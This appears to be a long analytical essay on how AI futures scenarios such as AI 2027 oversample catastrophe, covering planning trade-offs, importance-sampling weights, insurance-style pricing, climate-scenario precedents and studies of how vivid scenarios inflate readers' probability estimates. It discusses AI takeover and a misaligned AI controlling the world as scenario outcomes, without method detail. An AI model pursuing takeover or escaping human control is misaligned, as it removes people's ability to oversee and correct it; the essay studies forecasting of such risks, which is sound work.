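If an effect as small as preventing one catastrophe in 56 million can justify a plan, an equally small increase in catastrophes can condemn one, and nobody can tell the two plans apart. For example, a scenario that alerts governments to a danger might also speed up a race to develop AI. Effects of a few per cent are easier to argue about, so the case for concentrating on extreme futures is strongest when it doesn't rely on astronomical losses. Someone could make that case by giving catastrophe a 10% chance and estimating that planning would prevent one in twenty.

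### Can slower futures wait?

Lifland accepts that a slow takeoff is plausible. On AXRP, he gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, but roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. He finds slower takeoffs "less pressing because we can do stuff about them later". The current plan already does fairly well in a slow future because it includes everything people will do once they see what is happening. It is also easier to adjust to having more time than expected than to having less. A planner who prepares for 2028 can use the extra years if AI arrives in 2040, but one who prepares for 2040 can't make up the lost time if it arrives in 2028.

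A June 2026 post from Multiplier gives another reason to lean towards early dates. It proposes that "timelines" should refer to when people will make the most important decisions, not to when AI reaches a given level of ability. If companies and governments settle the main questions before superintelligence exists, efforts to influence them must also come before then.

But some work for slow futures has to start now. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill cite reaching students, supporting politicians who are still in junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China. These efforts wouldn't produce results by 2027 and would be less valuable if they began in 2034. Resources would also have more time to grow in a slow future. They say the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically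 grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times.

They also raise a consideration that the usual argument leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one. So they each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible, for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

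| Full automation by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both consider 2035 the best case. They rate 2027 lower mainly because a sudden takeoff could let a handful of people seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then. Setting aside which date is likelier, someone should focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by 29% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case by Taylor's estimates, or 54% more by MacAskill's. They find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could do this. They doubt that funders could, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future by means other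 than preventing a takeover, they tentatively favour 2045.

The numbers are guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Their estimates for 2027 also differ from each other by a factor of about five, which is more than any of the differences between dates. Even so, which period to prepare for depends on who is preparing. A safety researcher at an AI company and a foundation with an endowment can agree on every probability and still have good reasons to prepare for different decades.

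In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues for planning across the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He points out that even Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied only a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. (Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier.) In July, Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that his own median was 2038, although he couldn't rule out arrival within the next nine months. He thinks governments should hedge against early AI while building the institutions and treaties that take many years.

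### Are extreme futures neglected?

The test counts only improvements on the current plan, so a future that nobody has planned for can score highly even if it is fairly unlikely. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that American leaders habitually leave such gaps in their plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends might take, and had to improvise. Sarma and colleagues likewise tell planners to guard against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

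This argument works well for a finance ministry, but less well for people who already work on AI risk. Ord thinks that the professionals trying to make the transition to AI go well are already hedging strongly against its early arrival. A commenter on his essay disagrees. He grants that there is plenty of alignment research, but says he has seen almost no research on how to solve AI's other problems if time were short. Both could be right, since people may be preparing for AI's early arrival by working on alignment while neglecting the other problems.

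We also can't assume that people will prepare for an ordinary future just because it is familiar. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work. If governments wait for large job losses before they begin, workers will go through the worst of those losses without protection.

### Do plans for hard cases work in easier ones?

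Cryptographers usually assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though Shlegeris notes that they don't believe this is the normal situation. They assume it because a method that keeps messages private from that eavesdropper will also work against one who reads only a few, and because if no method works, they learn that they need some other protection. Alignment researchers do something similar when they design training methods on the assumption that nobody can inspect a model's inner workings. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

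Sarma and colleagues make the equivalent claim for government. They want planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and especially those for which preparation is lacking, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. Experience suggests, they write, that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also serve in less demanding ones. They don't say what experience they have in mind. (Language models drafted most of their report, under the direction of human researchers, which makes it harder still to know whose experience it is.)

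If the claim is true, it can change the result. In the earlier example, planning that prevented one catastrophe in a hundred gained 1.0 unit, less than the 1.8 from planning for the ordinary future. If it also captured half the savings available in the ordinary future, it would gain another 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, and its total of 1.9 would be slightly higher. But a fair comparison also counts what planning for the ordinary future would contribute in a catastrophe. If that planning prevented just one catastrophe in 500, it would gain another 0.2, and its total of 2.0 would be higher again.

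The analogy with cryptography is also imperfect. A weak eavesdropper can do nothing that a strong one can't, so a defence against the strong one covers both. But a slow AI future has problems that a fast one lacks, such as a decade of falling wages for office workers, and a plan to shut down data centres within hours wouldn't help with them. Sarma and colleagues recognise this by separating investments that help in any future, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems, from strategies that depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

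If an investment would help in every future, as a government testing office might, a catastrophe scenario isn't needed to justify it. The scenario is useful when it changes the design, for instance by showing that the office would have to test a model in three days when it had planned on three months. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether preparations for disasters really do help in other situations.

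### Why the best plan is usually a mixture

So far the planner has put all her effort into one future, but the first few people assigned to a problem usually achieve more than the last few. Suppose that results grow with the square root of effort, so that a quarter of her staff could achieve half of what the whole staff could. The next table gives her total expected gain for different divisions of the staff, first if the full staff would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred and then if it would prevent one in twenty. It leaves out any transfer between plans.

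| Share of staff on the catastrophe | Gain if the full staff prevents 1 in 100 | Gain if the full staff prevents 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.06 | 4.06 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 4.81 |
| 75% | 1.77 | 5.23 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 5.31 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5.00 |

She does best when moving one more person from either future to the other would gain nothing. With these numbers, the catastrophe should get about 24% of the staff in the less favourable case, even though it ranks below the ordinary future in a head-to-head comparison. In the more favourable case, it ranks well above the ordinary future and should get about 89%, which leaves about 11% for the ordinary future.

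This makes it hard to defend either ignoring extreme futures or planning for nothing else. The practical dispute is over how to divide the planning, which depends on how much good it would do. In this example, if planning would prevent one catastrophe in twenty rather than one in a hundred, the catastrophe's share of the staff nearly quadruples, and people who study AI could easily disagree that much about how many it would prevent.

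### Planning for a future and writing about it

All of this concerns how to divide planning effort, and it doesn't follow that writers should divide their scenarios the same way. A government might spend most of its effort on fast takeoff and find that it needs engineers, legal powers and a rehearsed chain of command, and that another superintelligence scenario would add nothing to those it already has.

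Scenario planning, the established method for using scenarios in decisions, requires a varied set of them. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, describes it as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. The ideal strategy works in all of them, and where none does, planners must judge which futures are likelier. A planner who considers only catastrophes can't discover that her strategy would do harm in an ordinary decade. But she can't consider every possible future either. One study that the group reviews describes the future of AI using 14 variables, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four.

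Convergence Analysis also finds much less published work on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe than on how one might happen. It suspects that work on avoiding catastrophe is more useful for choosing a strategy, because it is easier to aim at a particular outcome than to avoid a whole set. The test supports the same conclusion, since a planner needs to know the best action in a future to score it, and a story in which everyone dies may never mention one. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is more helpful here than the race ending because it at least shows people doing something that works.

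Lifland also set slower takeoffs aside because some of them are harder to analyse. That difficulty is a reason for a planner with a deadline to start elsewhere, but it may be a reason for a writer to choose them, because people could learn the most from a worked-out scenario of a future they find hard to think through.

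## If extreme futures are oversampled, what must correct for it?

A writer who accepts the argument from stakes may write about catastrophe far more often than its probability alone would justify. Statisticians do something similar when they estimate the average damage from a type of event that is usually minor but very occasionally ruinous. In a method called importance sampling, they sample the ruinous cases more often than chance would produce them, then give each of those cases less weight so that the average still comes out right. Scenario writers who concentrate on extreme futures also oversample them, but mostly leave the reweighting to their readers.

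Weighting each scenario by p/q corrects for oversampling, where p is the probability of its kind of future and q is that kind's share of the scenarios. The government adviser had eight extreme scenarios in ten but put the chance of an extreme future at 20%. When she judges what is likely to happen, she should count each extreme scenario as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a scenario, and each of the other two as 0.8/0.2, or four. One ordinary scenario then counts as much as sixteen extreme ones.

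### Why ten typical scenarios aren't enough

In a hypothetical case, advanced AI has a 90% chance of causing a loss of 1 unit, a 9% chance of a loss of 10, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.8, and the catastrophe accounts for 10 of that.

Suppose a planner doesn't know these losses and can learn how bad a future is only by working through a scenario of it. She has time for ten. If she picks them in proportion to their probability, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a catastrophe, and her average loss will then be about 1.8. If one is a catastrophe, her average will be about 100, so she will almost never get close to 11.8.

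So the scenario writer should pick catastrophes more often. One way is to give each future a share of the scenarios in proportion to its probability times its loss. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) uses a different rule, in which the share is proportional to p × |u − E[u]|, where p is the outcome's probability, u is how good or bad it is, and E[u] is the average of u over all outcomes. This rule favours outcomes far from the average in either direction.

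| Loss | Probability | Share by p × loss | Weight | Share by Lieder's rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.6% | 11.8 | 49.2% | 1.83 |
| 10 | 9% | 7.6% | 1.18 | 0.8% | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% | 0.012 | 50.0% | 0.02 |

When the shares follow p × loss, every loss multiplied by its weight equals 11.8, so a single scenario would give the planner the right answer. But she needs that answer to work out the shares. Lieder's rule has the same problem because it depends on E[u], which she is trying to estimate. In practice she would have to start from a guess, such as one based on how similar decisions turned out in the past.

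With Lieder's rule, she divides the weighted losses by the total of the weights instead of by the number of scenarios. Suppose her ten scenarios are five mild futures and five catastrophes. A plain average of their losses is 500.5. The weighted losses add up to 5 × 1.83 × 1 + 5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or about 109, and the weights add up to 9.25, so her estimate is 11.8. If chance gives her three catastrophes or seven, she gets about 6 or about 26, which is still much better than 1.8 or 100.

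The method works only if she remembers the weights. A reader who sees that 85% of the scenarios are catastrophes and takes that as the chance of catastrophe overestimates it by a factor of 85. Under Lieder's rule, the reader would overestimate it by a factor of 50.

### Do people already think this way?

Terrorist attacks and plane crashes come to mind very easily. Lieder and colleagues, who are psychologists, argue that this is a sensible use of limited time, because nobody can imagine every consequence of a choice. The usual explanation is that it is a flaw in human reasoning.

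Their example is Russian roulette. If someone deciding whether to play imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, five in six will be harmless, and he would have to imagine 51 outcomes to turn the game down at least 99.99% of the time. If he imagines outcomes by their importance, one is enough, because the first he thinks of will almost certainly be his death. For a one-in-a-million disaster, he would have to imagine nearly 700,000 outcomes in proportion to their probability to have even a 50% chance of including it.

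His single imagined death makes his estimate of the risk about six times too high. That error doesn't matter here, since he only needed to know whether to play. But the argument shows only that oversampling disasters can lead to better choices, even though it leaves people with worse beliefs about how common disasters are.

In a test of this idea, 100 people online estimated how many American adults had gone through each of 37 events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and rated how extreme each event was. Among the 78 who passed attention checks, the more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate how many adults had gone through it (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and underestimated house moves by about half. But the extreme events were mostly rare as well, and people may overestimate rare events of any kind.

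Lieder and his co-authors therefore also used earlier experiments by Madan and colleagues, in which people repeatedly chose between doors that won or lost them points. One door gave either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability. People recalled the extreme results more readily and thought they were more common, although they weren't. These experiments are better evidence that extremity has its own effect, at least for small numbers of points.

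The tendency may still be too weak to make people guard against rare disasters. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports another experiment in which people learned the odds from experience. They chose as though rare events were rarer than they were. Making the rare event extreme reduced this error, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. So a scenario writer can fairly claim to supply something that experience doesn't, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover and a planner who relied on her memory would give it no weight.

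### Counting severity twice

A yes-or-no choice can sometimes be made correctly by counting scenarios without weighting them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would destroy 1,000 units of value. A precaution would prevent it completely but use up 2 units in every future, for a net gain of 998 units if the catastrophe would have happened and a loss of 2 otherwise. If writers choose scenarios in proportion to probability times the difference the precaution makes, about 83% of the scenarios will be catastrophes. The precaution comes out ahead in most scenarios, and it is worth taking. If it used up 15 units instead, only about 40% of the scenarios would be catastrophes, so it would come out behind in most of them, and it would not be worth taking.

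The counting works because severity has already affected which scenarios exist. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may decide this way, imagining a few outcomes and tallying which option does better in each. Their rule for choosing between two options ignores any outcome in which both do equally well, just as a catastrophe nobody can affect adds nothing to the stakes.

If the reader takes 85% as the probability of catastrophe and multiplies it by the loss of 1,000, she will pay up to 850 units for a precaution that is worth at most 10. She has counted severity twice, because the writers already used it to choose the scenarios. A careful official could easily make this mistake, because she has been trained to weigh likelihood against severity.

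### How AI scenarios differ from a sample

Importance sampling assumes that every case is an independent draw, but AI scenarios borrow from one another, as the follow-up to *AI 2027* does. If ten scenarios all assume that AI can soon take over AI research, and that assumption is false, all ten are wrong for the same reason, so together they may hold little more information than one.

Nobody coordinates which futures get written about, either. If a hundred writers each correctly work out which single future most deserves attention, all hundred in the example will choose the catastrophe, even though the p × loss rule calls for only about 85 to do so. Weighting the scenarios can't correct this, because any weighted average of a hundred losses of 1,000 is still 1,000. For weighting to work, every future that contributes to the average must have some chance of appearing in the sample. For AI,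 somebody therefore has to write about the slow, muddled decade, even if it is nobody's first choice.

Readers seldom receive weights, and many would have trouble using them. A relative weight is useless to someone who has read only one scenario, because that weight divided by the total is always 1. That reader needs an absolute probability, such as "futures broadly like this one have about a 1% chance". The footnote in *AI 2027* about its authors' later median dates is a partial correction, since readers who notice it can see that the story runs early, but it doesn't help them judge whether the story is too grim.

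Someone also has to decide what counts as "broadly like this one", because a 1% chance that AI kills most of humanity is a very different claim from a 1% chance that it does so with a biological weapon in 2030.

### Can anyone supply the weights?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI reliably enough to guide government policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted 2026) considers how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. A forecaster could cite similar past events, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much help in predicting whether anyone will build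 superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster could instead reason from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. That works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but no comparable theory exists for AI, so the forecaster has only his own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to someone announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Such an estimate shouldn't be trusted without evidence, yet people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it includes a number.

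Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models harms people who would benefit from them, and it owes those people a reason they could accept. They don't object to forecasts in general, or to companies using these privately. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

Some of the forecasters' own allies concede much of this. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. As a partial remedy, Harford describes how the institute's AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Those could happen soon enough for people to check the forecasts, and a forecaster who does badly on them deserves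 less trust on extinction. Doing well would be weaker evidence, since small disasters may have different causes from large ones.

Even a poor weight can be much better than none, though. Suppose half the scenarios in a collection describe catastrophes. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% would give each of those scenarios a weight of 0.04, and one who puts it at 10% would give each a weight of 0.2. Although their weights differ by a factor of five, both forecasters would conclude that catastrophes are overrepresented at least fivefold. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that a government deciding how much freedom to restrict needs to know which forecaster is right.

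Their argument is also a problem for people who defend the concentration on catastrophe. Every rule for how much to oversample depends on the probability p, so if nobody can estimate p, nobody can say whether catastrophes deserve 85% of the scenarios or 5%. But governments can't entirely avoid judging probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, but a government that ignores alien invasions has already judged them to be very unlikely.

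### The same argument about climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued about this 25 years ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions for the twenty-first century. It used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. The IPCC didn't assign likelihoods to the scenarios because it thought doing so was impossible.

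Climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that combating global warming requires people first to assess how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) took the opposite view in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes without trying to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the IPCC's scenarios.

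Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, summarise the best argument on Schneider's side, which is that if experts don't supply probabilities, politicians will invent their own to suit their purposes. Anyone else who uses the scenarios will also assign probabilities. A civil servant who averages all 40, for example, gives each a weight of one fortieth, whether or not anybody thinks that reasonable.

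They nevertheless oppose a single set of agreed probabilities. They argue that policymakers tend to believe whichever expert distribution fits their existing values and priorities. People also tend to treat a number as a fact about the world when it only summarises somebody's assumptions. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people act on what they learn about the future, which makes their behaviour very hard to predict. For example, a frightening emissions forecast might lead governments to cut emissions. They suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. The AI Futures Project's November dates are similarly conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down very much.

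Lempert and colleagues propose starting with a policy instead of probabilities. Analysts simulate the policy in thousands of futures and separate those where it does well from those where it does badly. They then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be better. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs 2 units and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A forecaster who puts that chance at 2% and another who puts it at 10% can both support it without settling their disagreement. If the precaution costs 50 units, the threshold is 5%, and their disagreement matters because only the second forecaster would support it.

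This reduces the need for exact weights but requires a wide range of scenarios, because analysts can find a policy's weak points only in the futures they include. Lempert and his co-authors say that critics should always ask which plausible futures the analysts left out. They accept that ordinary probabilities are more useful where scientists understand a problem well or where there is little chance to hedge. The disagreement continued in 2020, when *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* again recommended early steps that leave room to change course later.

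### Asking underwriters to price the story

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a weight to each AI catastrophe story before anyone uses it. One group would write detailed accounts of catastrophes, and a separate community of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability of each event over some period and the losses if it happened. The organisation running the process would combine these estimates with ones from real events, publish the result alongside the story, and commission another story.

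Their model for this comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. An insurer can look up which of its customers are downwind and add up the claims.

The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer who has spent months on a story about an AI-assisted pandemic may come to find it plausible, while an underwriter reading it for the first time can give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. In that case, someone who had never heard the story might judge the risk more accurately.

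Carpenter and his co-authors also calculate how much expected loss people overlook by not speculating. Suppose an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If an analyst who doesn't use scenarios has only a 30% chance of thinking of it, she will on average leave out $70 million of that. But this calculation assumes the underwriters' price is correct. Carpenter and his co-authors admit that when no catastrophe has happened there is "no reality check", and they treat the underwriters' errors as noise that averages out. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we have no grounds for assuming the errors average out.

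The terrorism precedent doesn't help much, because the government mainly asks insurers about losses, not how likely the bomb is. Insurers have experience pricing damaged offices and injured workers. Readers of AI scenarios lack an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and underwriters would have little more evidence for one than anyone else.

Small errors could also add up. Suppose the writers produce a hundred separate catastrophes, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the underwriters are reluctant to go below 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%, but the underwriters' estimates would imply almost 10%. Carpenter and his co-authors recognise that the choice of stories may be biased towards the overdramatic, and recommend varied teams and audits. They maintain that even biased speculation improves risk estimates as long as it keeps producing new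 scenarios. That seems too generous, since adding a scenario at ten times its true probability can make the total less accurate.

The underwriters could also assign probabilities to scenarios that aren't catastrophes, such as one in which AI disappoints for a decade or one in which it slowly pushes down office wages. If they gave the disappointing decade a 30% chance and an AI takeover 1%, both figures might be wrong, but a reader would know which scenario the underwriters thought more likely, and by roughly how much.

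## Do extreme scenarios distort readers' probability estimates?

Few AI scenarios come with a probability, so readers usually have to judge for themselves how likely the story is. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and have found several ways that describing an event can make it seem more likely. The experiments below concern elections, floods, investments and the break-up of Canada, so they can suggest how an AI scenario might affect readers' estimates, but not how much *AI 2027* affected them.

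### Picturing an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter's victory thought it more likely than those who imagined Ford's. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record.

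Psychologists had suggested that explaining an imaginary event makes it seem more likely because the explanation supplies causes. But Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, so imagining it seems to have been enough. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If that is right, a badly argued AI scenario could affect readers as much as a well-argued one, provided they could picture it as easily.

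The experiment compares students who imagined Carter winning with students who imagined him losing. Carter won, so the first group had more accurate expectations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imagining an event makes people less accurate.

Imagining something can also change what people do. In a later experiment, homeowners who imagined enjoying a cable television service were more likely to subscribe to it. Other researchers found that imagining the same event repeatedly strengthens the effect. Someone who reads five stories about an AI takeover may therefore find a takeover more believable after each one, even if the last four are based only on the first.

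Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, apply this research to scenarios about AI and national security. They warn that fear can lead to "probability neglect", in which people respond to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. They add that people find a scenario more plausible when it fits what they already believe, so the same story might alarm a worried reader further and leave a sceptic unmoved. Their report draws on earlier psychology and includes no new experiments.

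### Adding a cause

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome together with a possible cause:

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
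|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries break off relations | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

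The flood estimates came from 245 students. The others came from 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of them were professional analysts and many had used scenarios in their work, but they made the same error.

The added detail makes a scenario seem more likely because it appears to explain the outcome. In another test, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at any age. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. An AI scenario consists largely of such explanations. In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's model weights explains why the race is close, and the close race explains why the committee might keep using a dangerous system. Each explanation makes the next event more believable, even though adding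 events makes the whole sequence less likely.

Learning something from the scenario could explain the analysts' answers about Poland, but it can't explain all the results. An analyst who hadn't thought of an invasion might reasonably raise her estimate of a diplomatic break after reading about one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted herself, and the estimates for the outcome alone may have been too low. But when 147 students each estimated both the percentage of men who had had heart attacks and the percentage who were over 55 and had had them, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though they had the same information for both answers.

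Tversky and Kahneman also point out that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally likely outcome that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose a fast takeoff requires twelve steps, each with a 94% chance of happening given the ones before. There is a 52% chance that at least one fails. A story can show the reader all twelve steps going well, but to appreciate how likely failure is, she has to keep in mind a dozen separate things that could go wrong, such as a recession, a war over chips or a technical dead end, each of which probably won't happen.

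### Spelling out the possibilities

People also give different estimates for different descriptions of the same event. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but people generally judge the longer version more likely. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler explain it in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, the judged probability of A rather than B is

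s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for that description. Spelling out a possibility tends to increase its support because it reminds people of cases they would otherwise have overlooked.

For example, suppose that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 10 for some reader, and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 90. Spelling out the catastrophe as a takeover, an engineered pandemic, an accidental war or anything else might double its support. Spelling out the alternative, with its stalled research, cautious regulators and disappointing products, might raise that side's support to 150:

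| What the reader sees | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both possibilities in brief | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Catastrophe spelled out | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Both spelled out | 20 | 150 | 12% |

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people judge a possibility more likely when its specific cases are listed, and less likely when the specific cases of the alternative are listed. So a collection in which eight of ten scenarios are extreme may affect readers' estimates partly because it leaves less extreme futures so vague.

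Perhaps people treat a list as a hint that the researcher thinks those cases matter. To test this, the researchers asked each participant to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the participant's telephone number. Participants had no reason to treat that digit as a hint, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

The effect doesn't always appear. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports that people's estimates for a possibility and its opposite sometimes add up to less than 100% and sometimes to more. So nobody can use a standard correction to work out how much a given scenario inflates its readers' estimates.

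### Does considering several scenarios help?

Scenario planners usually recommend writing several scenarios, partly so that people don't fixate on one. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

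The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. Specialists whom Tetlock calls "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters, were affected most. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, did better because they dismissed the stranger possibilities.

A total of 158% is an error whatever the truth about Canada. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 40% chance into about 25%. But this recovers the original beliefs only if the exercise inflated all the estimates by the same proportion. Hardly any readers of an AI scenario write down probabilities for every possible future, so most wouldn't know if their estimates added up to 158%.

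In a 1993 study of scenario planning, Schoemaker suggests that overestimating a scenario's probability can be useful. People tend to be overconfident, for instance by giving too narrow a range for next year's oil price. After two experiments on such ranges and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent, he concluded that scenario planning seems to work by using some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract others, such as overconfidence. On this view, an AI scenario that makes a remote possibility seem more likely than it is might help a finance minister who is certain that little will change, but it would harm someone who already expects disaster.

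*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments with experts in the field. Contrary to earlier research, using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. Their opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they were considering.

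These experiments are closer than Carroll's to what government planners do, although they concern how good investments are rather than how likely events are. They suggest that the scenarios' content matters more than their number. Ten scenarios in which an emergency power to shut down data centres prevents a disaster will probably improve an official's opinion of that power, even if all ten are variations on the same future.

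### How people misread *AI 2027*

Many people took the year in the title of *AI 2027* for the authors' prediction. The authors had noted in a footnote that 2027 was close to their most likely year but earlier than their medians. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to a focus on dates that the team hadn't anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median.

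The team added its more prominent note in November 2025, but it didn't prevent the next misunderstanding. When newspapers covered the authors' new forecasting model that winter, the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 of three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that AI would reach some milestone, such as AGI, in 2027.
- Several papers compared the authors' old mode with the new model's prediction, which used median settings.
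- Several papers attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings and the page said so.

The next table shows how long the delay looks under different comparisons. It treats a year without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title year with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |
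| Title year with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's old and new medians | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old and new medians | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |

Both authors' most likely year moved even less. Lifland said on AXRP that it was around 2028 or 2029, only a year or two after the year in the title.

Inc's headline announced that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". In AI 2027, that happens in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. Its authors weren't sure that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill all humans. Lifland says he puts the chance below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. They had to choose some fate for the humans in the story, and the headline reported their choice as a prediction.

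The project accepted some of the blame, admitting that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. It also said that people other than journalists had struggled to understand how its forecasts had changed. That makes it harder to blame the confusion on careless reporting, although headlines are poor evidence of what a million visitors came to believe.

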